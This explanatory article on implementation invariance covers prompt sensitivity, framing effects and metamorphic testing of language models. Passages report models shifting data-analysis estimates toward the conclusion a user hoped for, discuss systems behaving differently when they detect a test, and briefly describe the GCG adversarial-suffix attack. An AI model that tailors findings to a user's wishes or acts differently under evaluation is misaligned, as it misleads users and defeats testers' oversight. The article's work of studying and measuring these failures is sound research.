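# Implementation invariance in AI systems: whether equivalent prompts and configurations yield equivalent behaviour

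## What implementation invariance means

An AI system has implementation invariance if its behaviour stays the same when its prompt or configuration changes in a way that should not matter. Typical changes are rewording a request, reordering the answer options, or moving the same model to different hardware. This matters because people test a system under one set of conditions and then rely on it under others. A score on a safety test describes a system in general only if a differently worded test would have produced about the same score.

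Language models' moral judgements can violate implementation invariance. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave 50,000 driving dilemmas to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small language model that Meta released in 2023. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose what the car does. For example, the car might carry on through a crossing and kill three elderly pedestrians, or swerve into a barrier and kill its three passengers. When the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", the model picked the first in 53% of its valid answers. Oh and Demberg then changed only the labels, to "(A)" and "(B)". The model now almost always either picked (B) or gave no valid answer, and its implied preferences (for the young or the old, for passengers or pedestrians) almost entirely reversed. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from 2024, still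 changed about a fifth of its answers after the same relabelling, and *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small rewordings flip the verdicts of newer models too.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It contains billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software then samples a token, which means picking one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

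A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely token. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of 66% and 34% at 0.6, the temperature in Oh and Demberg's experiment. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

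The prompt is the text the model receives, and much of it may not come from the user. Companies usually put a system prompt before the user's words to give standing instructions about role, tone and rules. Most models the public uses have also had instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and good responses to them. Without it, a model may well continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Many models now run inside a scaffold, a program that provides instructions, tools and memory and manages turn-taking. A coding agent, for example, is a model plus a scaffold that lets it read files, run commands and see the results.

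Because of sampling, one prompt can produce many answers, so a system's behaviour is a probability distribution over outputs. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes to estimate this distribution by running the same task many times under fixed conditions and counting the results. Answers that mean the same but differ in wording go into one category before the count, since otherwise trivial differences in wording would split the distribution. This sorting is part of the measurement, so researchers have to validate it too.

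Equal behaviour therefore means equal distributions of answers, and comparing single answers can mislead. If a model picks the first course of action with 60% probability under both sets of labels, its behaviour has not changed, but a tester who draws one answer under each set will see different choices 48% of the time.

### The definition

Write *x* for the input, such as a dilemma, and *c* for the configuration, which takes in everything else that shapes the output: labels and layout, system prompt, temperature, hardware, scaffold. The system maps *x* and *c* to a distribution over outputs. Let *g* be a change to *x*, to *c* or to both that someone has declared incidental, meaning that it gives the system no reason to behave differently. Call an output from before the change *Y* and an output from after it *Y′*. Finally, let *h* and *h′* be rules that sort the outputs into outcomes, *h*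 for those from before the change and *h′* for those from after it. The system is invariant under *g* if, for every outcome *k*,

P(*h*(*Y*) = *k*) = P(*h′*(*Y′*) = *k*).

The sorting rules match up the outputs. In the driving case, *h* sorts "Case 1" and *h′* sorts "(A)" into the same outcome, such as "carry on through the crossing". If the tester keeps the letters but swaps the two courses of action, *h′* must sort "(B)" into the outcome that *h* sorts "(A)" into, because each action now has the other letter. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write plain invariance as *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). They call the case *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g′*(*f*(*x*)) equivariance, where a change to the input should change the output correspondingly. Once the tester has matched the outputs, the same test works for both invariance and equivariance.

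Free-text responses are much harder to match than outputs limited to two labels. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) compare responses to pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. They define behaviour as a response's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone, and want its distribution to be approximately the same for both prompts. Some of their methods first apply fixed rules that change "she" to "he", or the reverse, so that pronouns do not count as a difference. They concede that no general procedure extracts behaviour from open-ended text, so in training they instead compare scores from a reward model, a second model that rates the quality of responses. This requirement is weaker because two responses with opposite advice can get the same score.

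Even with perfect matching, exact equality is an unrealistic standard. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely put a model of the standard design into different internal states. The internal state is a very smooth function of the weights, so for any two prompts, the difference between the states is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. The first case is impossible because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts. Training starts from random weights, which fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and its updates do not move them into it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof from internal states to next-token probabilities. Both proofs treat weights as exact real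 numbers, whereas actual hardware stores them with limited precision. However, Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state. Adding even one comma should therefore change the next-token probabilities, though perhaps only very slightly.

A usable definition therefore needs a tolerance. The system is invariant under *g* to within ε if the distance between the two distributions of outcomes is at most ε. A convenient measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability for each outcome. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

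The opening case has three outcomes: first course, second course and no valid answer. When the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", these made up about 42%, 37% and 20% of all 50,000 responses. With letters as labels, the first course's share fell to almost zero, so the distance between the pooled distributions is at least roughly 0.4. The average distance for single dilemmas must be at least as large, because pooling can cancel differences between dilemmas but cannot create them. The case therefore fails the test for invariance under any sensible choice of ε.

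The intended use determines how small ε should be and whether the limit should apply to every input or only to the average. An average distance of 0.02 over 1,000 dilemmas could mean a complete reversal in 20 of them. Long tasks need more care because small shifts accumulate. If a change shifts the distribution by 0.01 at each of 100 steps, the distributions of whole runs can end up 0.63 apart.

### Where the phrase comes from

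The phrase "implementation invariance" comes from research on explaining neural networks. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) studies attribution methods, which divide the credit for a network's output among the features of its input. For an image classifier, such a method might show which pixels led to the label "fireboat". The paper calls two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, even if they work differently inside. Its axiom of implementation invariance requires the attributions for two such networks to be identical. It argues that a network often has more adjustable weights than it needs, so training may arrive at either of two settings that compute the same function, and an explanation of the output should not depend on which one it reached.

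Two established methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, break the axiom. Both replace gradients (rates of change at a point) with differences over a finite step and combine these layer by layer. For gradients, the chain rule guarantees that the result does not depend on the intermediate layers. The chain rule does not hold in general for finite differences, so the explanation can depend on how the network is built. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's claim that its method was the only one to satisfy a certain set of axioms. They keep the axiom of implementation invariance, which requires an attribution to depend only on the mathematical mapping from inputs to outputs.

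An invariance requirement for behaviour has the same form as the 2017 axiom. One decides which differences are mere implementation and requires the thing of interest to be the same across them. But the axiom constrains the explanation and takes the networks' behaviour as given. Applied word for word to behaviour, it would be empty, since two systems with equal outputs for all inputs behave alike by definition. Functional equivalence is also a mathematical fact, whereas someone has to judge whether two prompts are equivalent and defend that judgement. And because a prompt is itself an input, rewording it is not a change of implementation in the 2017 sense. Moving the same weights to other hardware comes closer to such a change.

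The phrase "implementation invariance" is rare in research on language models. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a model's ability to predict the output of programs that perform the same task but are written differently. Most researchers use "prompt sensitivity", the degree to which a model's output depends on how a request is worded or formatted, or the broader terms "consistency" and "robustness". Pres and colleagues, who prefer "self-consistency", include logical agreement between answers to different questions, and "robustness" often covers resistance to deliberate attacks. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) uses a closer term, "contextual invariance", for the assumption that outputs depend only on information relevant to the task. Adding even minimal, uninformative context violated this assumption in every model tested.

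### Determinism, accuracy and resistance to attack

A system is deterministic if the same input and configuration always give the same output. Invariance does not require this. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models had to draw numbers from a stated distribution. The request came in four versions, including one phrased as a question and another that began with an irrelevant remark about mild weather. A system that does this well gives varying numbers, but with the same distribution under every version. After additional training on a single wording, the results of all 12 models tested varied less across the four versions. A system can also be deterministic without being invariant. At a temperature of 0, a model could answer "Case 1" every time under one set of labels and "(B)" every time under the other, and a tester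 who only repeated the same prompt would miss the difference.

Accuracy can hide a lack of invariance. If a model gets 80% of a set of two-option questions right under each of two wordings, it may still have changed 40% of its answers, because the errors can fall on different questions. A system can also be invariant but useless. One that always answers "no" to questions in a fixed yes-or-no format is invariant under every rewording that preserves the meaning of "no". One version of the open model OLMo came close to this, choosing "Case 2" in 99% of Oh and Demberg's dilemmas. Changing the punctuation would not reveal such a habit, but swapping the contents of the two cases would, because the chosen label should then change. Pres and colleagues warn that a model trained only to be consistent may settle on overcautious answers that avoid contradiction but help nobody, so they would also reward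 helpfulness during training.

Some tests combine the two properties. Gao and colleagues use a score called strict output consistency, which gives a model credit for a problem only if it correctly predicts the output of every version of the program on every test case. GPT-5 reached 85% with a plain prompt. For the remaining 15%, the score alone is not enough to tell whether GPT-5 gave different answers for equivalent programs or the same wrong answer for all of them.

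Resistance to deliberate attack concerns the worst input an adversary can find, while tests of invariance usually sample changes that ordinary users and engineers make routinely. One automated attack, GCG, repeatedly substitutes single tokens and keeps whatever works best; a typical run tries hundreds of candidates at each of hundreds of steps. A model might refuse a harmful request in a hundred natural paraphrases and still comply when a string from such a search follows it. Another model might withstand every attack of this kind and yet reverse its choice in a driving dilemma when "Case 1" becomes "(A)". The two properties overlap when the attacker's string is meaningless, because a system that was invariant under all meaningless additions would be immune to it. Invariance offers no protection against an attacker who poses as a doctor with an emergency, because the false story would be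 a reason to answer differently if it were true, so the change is not incidental.

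## When two prompts or configurations count as equivalent

The definition of invariance applies only once someone has declared a change incidental, and people can disagree about that. The case for expecting the same behaviour after such a change is a short argument:

1. A system's behaviour should depend only on relevant considerations, which are features of the prompt or situation that give it a reason to behave one way rather than another.
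2. This feature is not a relevant consideration.
3. So the system's behaviour should not depend on this feature.

In the driving dilemmas, the number of people who would die is a relevant consideration and the label "(A)" is not.

Few people would reject premise 1, which is close to true by definition. The one awkward case is a tie. If two options are equally good, something irrelevant has to settle the choice. Picking the first one listed does no harm to a single user, but over a million users it sends all the business to whichever of two equally good shops is listed first. Breaking ties at random would avoid this, and the distribution of answers would stay the same when someone reordered the list.

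Most disputes concern premise 2. A feature can be unimportant in itself but still indicate something important. A spelling mistake does not change what a medicine does, but it may suggest that the writer is a child. A tester therefore has to show that the feature is neither a reason in itself nor evidence of one to establish premise 2.

### The same requirement in decision theory

Decision theorists applied this requirement to people long before anyone applied it to language models. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call it the principle of invariance, under which different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. They note that the economist Kenneth Arrow had called it extensionality, a term from logic for the rule that two descriptions of the same thing are interchangeable. They also rank the main assumptions of expected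 utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, by how hard they are to reject. Many theorists have given up the weakest, but all of them accept invariance. Most do not state it, because models that represent an option as a set of outcomes with probabilities omit how the option was described.

People nevertheless violate the principle. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, the United States is preparing for a disease that is expected to kill 600 people, and respondents choose between two programmes. One group of 152 people read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody; 72% chose A. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under programme C, while programme D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would; only 22%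 chose C. A and C have the same outcome, because 400 people die if 200 of the 600 survive, and B and D are equivalent in the same way. The share choosing the certain outcome was 50 percentage points lower in the second group, a total variation distance of 0.5 between the two groups' choices.

In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life makes less difference than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt size of a gain or loss equals the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain then has a value of 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 has a value of 8.2, so people prefer the certain option. When the outcomes are counted as losses, 400 certain deaths have a felt loss of 20.0 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths has a felt loss of 16.3, so people prefer the gamble.

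One reply is that the two descriptions convey different information. "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean "at least 200". By the same logic, "400 people will die" might mean "at least 400", which would make A better than C. The choice of words may also reveal what the speaker expects. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) points out that the first version starts from 600 deaths and the second from none. Someone who talks about lives saved may be hinting that 200 survivors would be a good result. Tversky and Kahneman observe that listeners often fail to distinguish what a speaker said from what was implied.

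This reply cannot explain all of their results. In another pair of problems, one group imagined being $300 richer and chose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. Another group imagined being $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Both problems state every amount, and both offer a choice between $400 for certain and an even chance of $300 or $500. Yet 72% of people chose the certain option in the first problem and 36% did in the second. A tester could check the reply on the disease problem by saying in one version that exactly 200 people will be saved and 400 will not, and in the other that exactly 400 will die and 200 will not, so that guesses about a missing number could not cause any remaining difference.

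Kahneman and Tversky also propose a test of equivalence, in which two versions are the same problem if people who see them together recognise them as equivalent. By that test the disease problem shows a real failure of invariance, because many respondents who saw both versions wanted to give consistent answers, although each original choice still appealed to them. The test is harder to apply to a language model. One could show the model both prompts and ask whether they differ in any way that matters, but if it wrongly answered yes, its inconsistency would not count as a failure. Translating every prompt into a standard form before the model sees it does not solve the problem, because whoever chooses the form must decide which differences count. Kahneman and Tversky ask, for example, whether a standard description of a health policy should give total deaths, deaths from all diseases or deaths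 from the disease in question.

### Four standards of equivalence

People may call two prompts equivalent in any of four senses. The prompts may have the same literal meaning, stating the same facts and making the same request. They may set the same task, so that a correct answer to one is also correct for the other. They may give the same evidence about the asker and the situation. Finally, the rules that govern the system, such as its developer's policies and the law, may permit the same behaviour in response to both. The pairs in this table are equivalent in some of these senses but not others.

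| Pair | Literal meaning | Task and correct answer | Evidence about asker and situation | Permitted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna has 3 apples and buys 4. How many has she?" / "Ben has 3 pears and buys 4. How many has he?" | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| "What cream helps an itchy rash?" / "Which topical agent is indicated for a pruritic rash?" | Same | Same | Different | Same |
| "What would the repair cost?" with and without a system prompt that forbids quoting prices | Same | Same | Same | Different |
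| "What dose should I take?" / "What dose should my baby take?", to a system that must refer all such questions to a pharmacist | Different | Different | Different | Same |

Whether two prompts count as equivalent depends on which outcome is being compared, so a claim of equivalence is incomplete unless it specifies that outcome. Someone who writes "pruritic" probably has medical training, so the reply can reasonably use technical language, but it should recommend the same cream. Under the definition, this depends on the tester's rule for sorting outputs. The two distributions should match when outputs are sorted by recommended cream, but they need not match when outputs are sorted by reading level.

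Whether two prompts count as equivalent can also depend on the system's job. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which one of the two actions breaks a moral rule, such as the rule against killing. They treated the order of the actions and the form of the question as incidental and averaged over them, with 60 samples per dilemma. They then changed the story by spelling out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with family. Nearly all models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

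Sauter and Schirmer do not conclude that all such shifts are faults. They suggest that a legal system may need to apply rules strictly, while a personal assistant may need to take account of relationships. Premise 2 would then be true of family ties in one product and false in the other. Vivid description is harder to defend as a reason for a shift. If the plain version already says that a gang is holding hostages, a reader could assume most of what "terrified screams" adds. The 132 people in Sauter and Schirmer's survey also shifted towards breaking the rule when reading the vivid versions, but this shows only that such details influence people, not that they should.

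### Wording as evidence

A serious objection to strict invariance is that wording carries information that a good listener uses. A doctor should answer a patient who says "my tummy hurts" differently from a colleague who says "acute abdominal pain."

Suppose that 10% of people who ask about rashes are clinicians, and that 80% of the clinicians and 5% of the others write "pruritic" rather than "itchy". Clinicians who write "pruritic" then make up 8% of all askers, and others who write it make up 4.5%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone who writes "pruritic" is a clinician is 8 / 12.5, or 64%, up from a base rate of 10%. A system whose whole response was the same for either word would fail to use good evidence about who is asking.

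This objection does not apply to changes in wording that carry no such evidence. The label "(A)" does not indicate that the asker would rather save the old than the young, so the asker's preferences cannot justify the reversals that Oh and Demberg found. Where wording does carry evidence, behaviour should change in proportion to that evidence and only in the respects it bears on. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) found that the environmental advice of 31 models shifted to mirror the ideology that users stated. A user's politics may be a good reason to suggest different goals or arguments, but not to change an estimate of how much carbon dioxide a flight emits.

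The objection also suggests a way to tell inference from mere sensitivity to wording. If both prompts say that the asker is a nurse, the word "pruritic" reveals almost nothing more about the asker's profession. A system that used wording only to infer the profession should respond nearly the same way to both prompts. If a large difference remains, something else is causing it. Testers can often make a disputed change incidental by stating in both versions whatever the wording might otherwise suggest.

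### Hard cases

The order of options is usually the easiest case. If a tester shuffles a list at random, the order carries no information about the question or the asker, and the two versions of the prompt pass all four standards. The few exceptions include an option such as "none of the above", which changes its meaning when it moves, and a scale from "never" to "always", which becomes confusing when shuffled. In ordinary conversation, a person who asks "Should I take the job in Leeds or the one in York?" may have named the favourite first, but this is weak evidence and should hardly affect the advice.

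A typo that leaves the meaning clear does not change the task or the correct answer. It may suggest that the user was in a hurry, has a small keyboard or is writing in a second language, but none of these affects the answer to most questions. A sudden string of garbled words may matter if the user has just reported a severe headache, because confusion can be a symptom. Other typos change the literal meaning. If the user types "500 mg" but meant "50 mg", the system receives a different question, and at most one can expect it to notice that the dose is implausible.

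A system can infer things from a user's dialect that it should not use in its decisions. Dialect is evidence about where someone grew up and perhaps about class or ethnicity, so two versions of a request in different dialects do not meet the same-evidence standard. A lender's chatbot should still give both applicants the same decision, because its rules should forbid judging creditworthiness by dialect. It may legitimately use dialect to interpret a request, because "tea" can mean an evening meal in parts of England and a drink elsewhere. The names and pronouns in Demir and colleagues' paired prompts raise the same problem, since a person's sex can be relevant to a diagnosis but should not affect advice on asking for a pay rise.

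Politeness mostly concerns tone. "Could you please check this contract?" and "Check this contract" make the same request, so the system should find the same errors. A warmer reply to the polite version does no harm. Abuse can change what a system may do if its developer allows it to end abusive conversations, but its answers should not get worse before the conversation ends.

Translation preserves literal meaning only approximately, and the language of a prompt suggests where the asker lives. Someone who asks in German which number to call for an ambulance probably needs 112, while someone who asks in English may need 911, 999 or another number. If equivalent prompts must have the same correct answer, these two are not equivalent unless both name the same country. A question in Spanish could come from any of about 20 countries, so a system that assumed one of them would be relying on weak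 evidence. When the answer does not depend on place, such as whether a proof is valid, it should be the same in every language.

A story told in the first person ("I read my sister's diary") and the same story in the third person ("A woman read her sister's diary") describe the same act, so the moral verdict should be the same. Other parts of the reply can differ, because a first-person narrator may need comfort or practical help. However, people tend to describe their own conduct favourably, so a careful listener may doubt a narrator's version of events more than a bystander's. That would justify asking for the other side of the story, and perhaps a more cautious verdict, but not a more lenient one. Later research on narration, covered under moral judgements, measures how much models' verdicts change with the narration.

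Some prompts contain signs that they are tests, such as an obviously invented company or a suspiciously convenient set of clues. A test and a real request can have the same literal meaning and the same correct answer but provide different evidence about the situation, since in a test nobody may be at risk. A developer still has good reason to require the same behaviour in both, which puts the pair under the standard of same permitted behaviour. This holds even if a refusal in the test would protect nobody, because people run tests to learn what a system will do in real use, and the results are worthless for that purpose if the system behaves differently whenever it detects a test. The system may also be wrong about being in a test, and mistaking a real emergency for an exercise does far more harm than the reverse. Explicit authorisation, however, does change what is permitted, as when the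 owner of a computer network hires someone to attack it as an exercise.

### A policy described as existing or as new

In October 2026, news reports described chatbots that supported existing policies about twice as often as new ones. The reports were based on *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, a paper by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo. Its most controlled part used pairs of policy dilemmas that differed only in framing. In one pair, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. A chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but when the staffer asked about repealing a pause already in force, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

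ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes how Wynes and colleagues tested six chatbots on 24 scenarios, which combined four topics, three user roles and two phrasings. In each scenario they raised the cost of a plan from 1% to 100% in one-point steps, and at each step they described the plan both as a proposal and as a policy already in force. This gave 4,800 prompts per chatbot and 28,800 responses in total. A separate AI model sorted the responses into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand. The chatbots recommended proceeding in about 70% of cases when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new. Only 6.2% of the variation came from which chatbot was answering, so the tendency was not limited to one company's product.

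ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a recommendation to proceed were 7.5 times higher under the existing framing. The two overall percentages imply an odds ratio of about 4.5. The larger figure probably comes from comparisons within the same scenario and chatbot, which usually give higher odds ratios than pooled answers.

This is a failure of invariance only if being the status quo is irrelevant, and often it is relevant. Repealing a policy takes time and money, people may have made plans around it, and a policy that has been in force for years has a record that a proposal lacks. Its existence is also some evidence that others weighed the costs and found them acceptable. Wynes concedes in the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) that favouring the status quo might be very good in other areas, for instance with proven medical advice. By the standards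 above, the two versions set a similar task but differ in literal meaning and in the evidence they give about the situation.

The size of the effect is harder to justify. Suppose that a chatbot accepts every loss up to some limit and rejects every larger one. Because the losses run evenly from 1% to 100%, its share of "proceed" answers equals its limit. Under this simplification, the average chatbot would introduce a policy only if the loss were no more than 34%, but would keep one with a loss of up to 70%. The burden of changing course would have to be equivalent to 36 percentage points of whatever the policy sacrifices. That seems far too much for a rule that switches off turbines during migration, since an operator could presumably stop applying it next season.

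A bias towards "no" could also explain part of the result. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes models that preferred inaction more than people did, and that tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that "yes" meant the same thing. A chatbot that answered "no" to both "Should we introduce the pause?" and "Should we repeal it?" would appear to favour the status quo even if it were only biased towards "no". Also asking "Should we keep it?" would distinguish the two explanations.

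People show a similar preference even when the costs of change seem irrelevant. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023) asked a large, nationally representative sample to evaluate a town layout that prioritised walking and cycling over driving. Participants who read that the layout was planned rated it lower than those who read that the same layout was already in place. This difference was larger than the effect of being a cyclist or a regular driver. Because participants were evaluating the layout itself, the trouble of building it does little to justify the lower ratings.

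To find out how much of the chatbots' preference is justified, a tester could state in both versions that the change would cost nothing to make, that nobody has relied on the current rule, and that experts have studied both options equally well. A fair-minded adviser should then give nearly the same recommendation under either framing. Any remaining part of the 36-point gap would count as a failure of invariance.

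### A stated preference about the result

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, hold that a system should respond to some differences between prompts and ignore others, which they call selective invariance. A model should give different estimates when it receives different data or a different question, but the same estimate when the only change is which result the user hopes for. They compare the model to a calculator, which would be broken if it returned 5 for "2+2" because the user said the answer needed to be 5.

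They tested the demand on simulated data, so they knew the right answer. The data covered prices at 50 hospitals over five years, and 18 of the hospitals took part in a merger. The merger gradually raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and had no effect in three others, for an average rise of about 4.2% by the end of the period. A competent but simpler analysis, which averages over all departments and all months after the merger, gives about 2%. They gave 14 models the data and the tools to run their own statistical analyses. A neutral prompt asked the models to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. A positive prompt said the user wanted to show that they do, and a negative prompt said the user wanted to show that they don't. Both of these prompts told the model to use the data to show this.

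Allen and Peterson ran each combination of model and prompt 30 times, or 15 times for Google's models, which were much more expensive. They repeated everything with the same data relabelled as shop revenues, which brought the total to 2,160 responses. GPT-5.2 extracted the conclusions and methods from the responses without being given the model or prompt that had produced them. A research assistant independently coded 46 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on statistical significance in about 95% of cases.

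Each model's score is the proportion by which its average estimate fell from the neutral prompt to the negative one. If the estimate for a department drops from 8% to 2%, the score is 0.75, and a perfectly stable model scores 0. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the most accurate models under the neutral prompt, but all gave much lower estimates under the negative one. Less accurate models were often more stable. The positive prompt generally raised the best models' estimates. The shop data showed the same overall pattern.

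The models' methods also changed with the prompt. They were generally most likely to correct for permanent differences between hospitals, a standard step in such an analysis, under the neutral prompt. Few models accounted for the merger's gradual effect, and those that did were mostly leading models given the positive prompt. Looking at later months makes the price rise appear larger, so the models used this sound technique more often when it served the user's stated goal.

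Allen and Peterson anticipate the objection that a helpful assistant should take the user's goal into account. They reply that it can do so by presenting the findings charitably, adding caveats or suggesting other analyses, while keeping its conclusions fixed. Similarly, in the rash example, the assistant may vary its vocabulary but must recommend the same cream. Their reply is persuasive for the estimates, because a researcher who wants to know what the merger did to prices is worse off with a number that depends on what they hope to find, especially if they can't tell from the response that it does.

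The calculator's user enters the same sum after stating a preference, but Allen and Peterson's users also change the request, from "determine the effect" to "show this effect". A lawyer who asks an expert to make the best case for a client is not asking for a neutral estimate, and both of them know it. In the negative prompt, the user also requests a conclusion that the data do not support, so an honest analyst would have to decline or explain the problem. The conclusion requested in the positive prompt is true. Part of the shift may therefore occur because the models are doing a different task, as instructed. A stricter test would keep the request to determine the effect in every version and add only a sentence such as "I hope that prices did not rise". The literal request, the data and the correct answer would then be the same, and the user's hope would give the model no reason to change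 its estimate.

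## How a test for invariance is designed

Tests for invariance take their basic method from software engineering. A tester normally checks a program by comparing its output with the right answer, but the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains that for many programs the right answer is unknown, ambiguous or impractical to establish. In 1998, Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed metamorphic testing for such cases, in which the tester compares the program's outputs for related inputs. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives squaring as an example. Someone who does not know the square of 4,817 still knows that −4,817 must have the same square, so a program that returns different results for the two numbers has a fault.

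The same reasoning works for language models. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) defines a metamorphic relation as an implication: if the inputs are related in a certain way, the outputs must be too. Invariance is the case in which the outputs must be the same. The tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input, runs the model on both and records a failure if the outputs break the relation. Nobody has to label any answers, so a single relation can generate millions of tests.

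Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier research and used 36 of them in about 560,000 tests of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The tasks included answering questions about a passage and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On average, the outputs violated the relation in 18% of tests. The datasets included correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could also count the wrong answers that the method missed. In about 27% of tests, the outputs satisfied the relation although the answer to the source input was wrong.

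A model can pass every invariance test by ignoring its input, so testers also need tests in which the output ought to change. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language-processing models that combines both kinds of test. One invariance test replaces a place name in a tweet about an airline, which should not affect how positive a model rates the tweet. One directional test adds a phrase such as "You are lame", which should not make the rating more positive. Google's commercial model failed 20.8% of the place-name tests and 34.6% of the tests with an added negative phrase. CheckList also includes simple questions with known answers, which catch a model that is consistently wrong.

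Directional tests can also rule out a trivial explanation of a result. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProtectionBench, 285 prompts about everyday mishaps in which a person or animal is in little danger but an object is about to be damaged. In one, an e-book reader falls into five centimetres of clean water where a Labrador is standing, and the model must say which it would deal with first. Jev 1.13, a model that picks from fixed options instead of writing text, chose the person or animal in 79% of its responses. To check whether this was just a fixed habit, Li and colleagues wrote ten prompts with a sturdy object in place of the living being, and ten in which the living being was in real danger. Jev chose whichever was at greater risk every time.

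### Choosing changes and writing variants

A tester starts by choosing incidental changes, preferably ones that users and engineers make in practice. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines how rewordings differ in prompts for model judges, which are language models that grade or classify another model's output. Some rewordings change the role ("You are an expert evaluator" or "Act as a judge") or the grammar of the instruction ("Compare" or "Your task is to compare"). Others turn a list of criteria into prose, make the output format requirement stricter or looser, or add explanation before the task. Changing one feature at a time makes the cause of a failure easier to find, while a crossed design, which tests every combination of features, also shows how they interact.

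Simple rules can generate some variants, for example by swapping two neighbouring letters or adding an irrelevant sentence. For full paraphrases, most testers now use a language model. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, had GPT-4o-mini translate each question through two randomly chosen languages and back into English. At least one had to be Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, which differ greatly from English. They generated 500 paraphrases of each question and kept the 50 furthest apart on a numerical measure of meaning. Selecting for distance makes the test demanding, but it also favours paraphrases whose meaning has drifted.

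The choice of variants determines what the result applies to. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) treat equivalent prompts as a probability distribution, since people use some wordings far more often than others. Nobody knows this distribution, so they approximate it with 30 rewordings written by language models. Their averages therefore describe performance on the models' rewordings, which may differ from what users write. Kunievsky and Evans checked for this kind of problem by having GPT-4o-mini play survey participants who read a description of a situation and wrote their own question. The two Llama models they tested this way gave qualitatively similar results.

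### Checking that the variants are equivalent

Faulty variants can produce many false alarms. When Cho and colleagues examined more than 900 failures by hand, only 62% were real. The most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that changed the input too much or too little. One rule for adding spelling mistakes turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which is too garbled to be a fair test. Other false alarms came from comparing outputs. For example, the software often failed to recognise that "unknown" and a longer answer with the same meaning were equivalent. Scoring rules can cause similar errors in measurements of accuracy, as the next section describes.

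Li and colleagues checked their paraphrases more thoroughly. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of the 285 ProtectionBench prompts once, with instructions to keep all the facts, numbers and options and not to add any hazards or moral rules. Two model judges, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then independently judged whether each rewrite had the same meaning as the original, kept the constraints of the task, was natural English and changed the wording substantially. Li and colleagues dropped a rewrite if either judge rejected it on any criterion, which left 262. They also read 50 of the paraphrases themselves and found no changes in meaning.

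The last criterion matters because a rewrite that changes only a comma would almost guarantee a good result. Letting either judge reject a rewrite also makes sense, because wrongly dropping a good paraphrase only shrinks the sample, while keeping a bad one can create a false failure. Li and colleagues did not replace or repair rejected rewrites, and they did not use the tested models' answers to decide which to keep. Otherwise, they could have selected paraphrases that happened to give the result they wanted.

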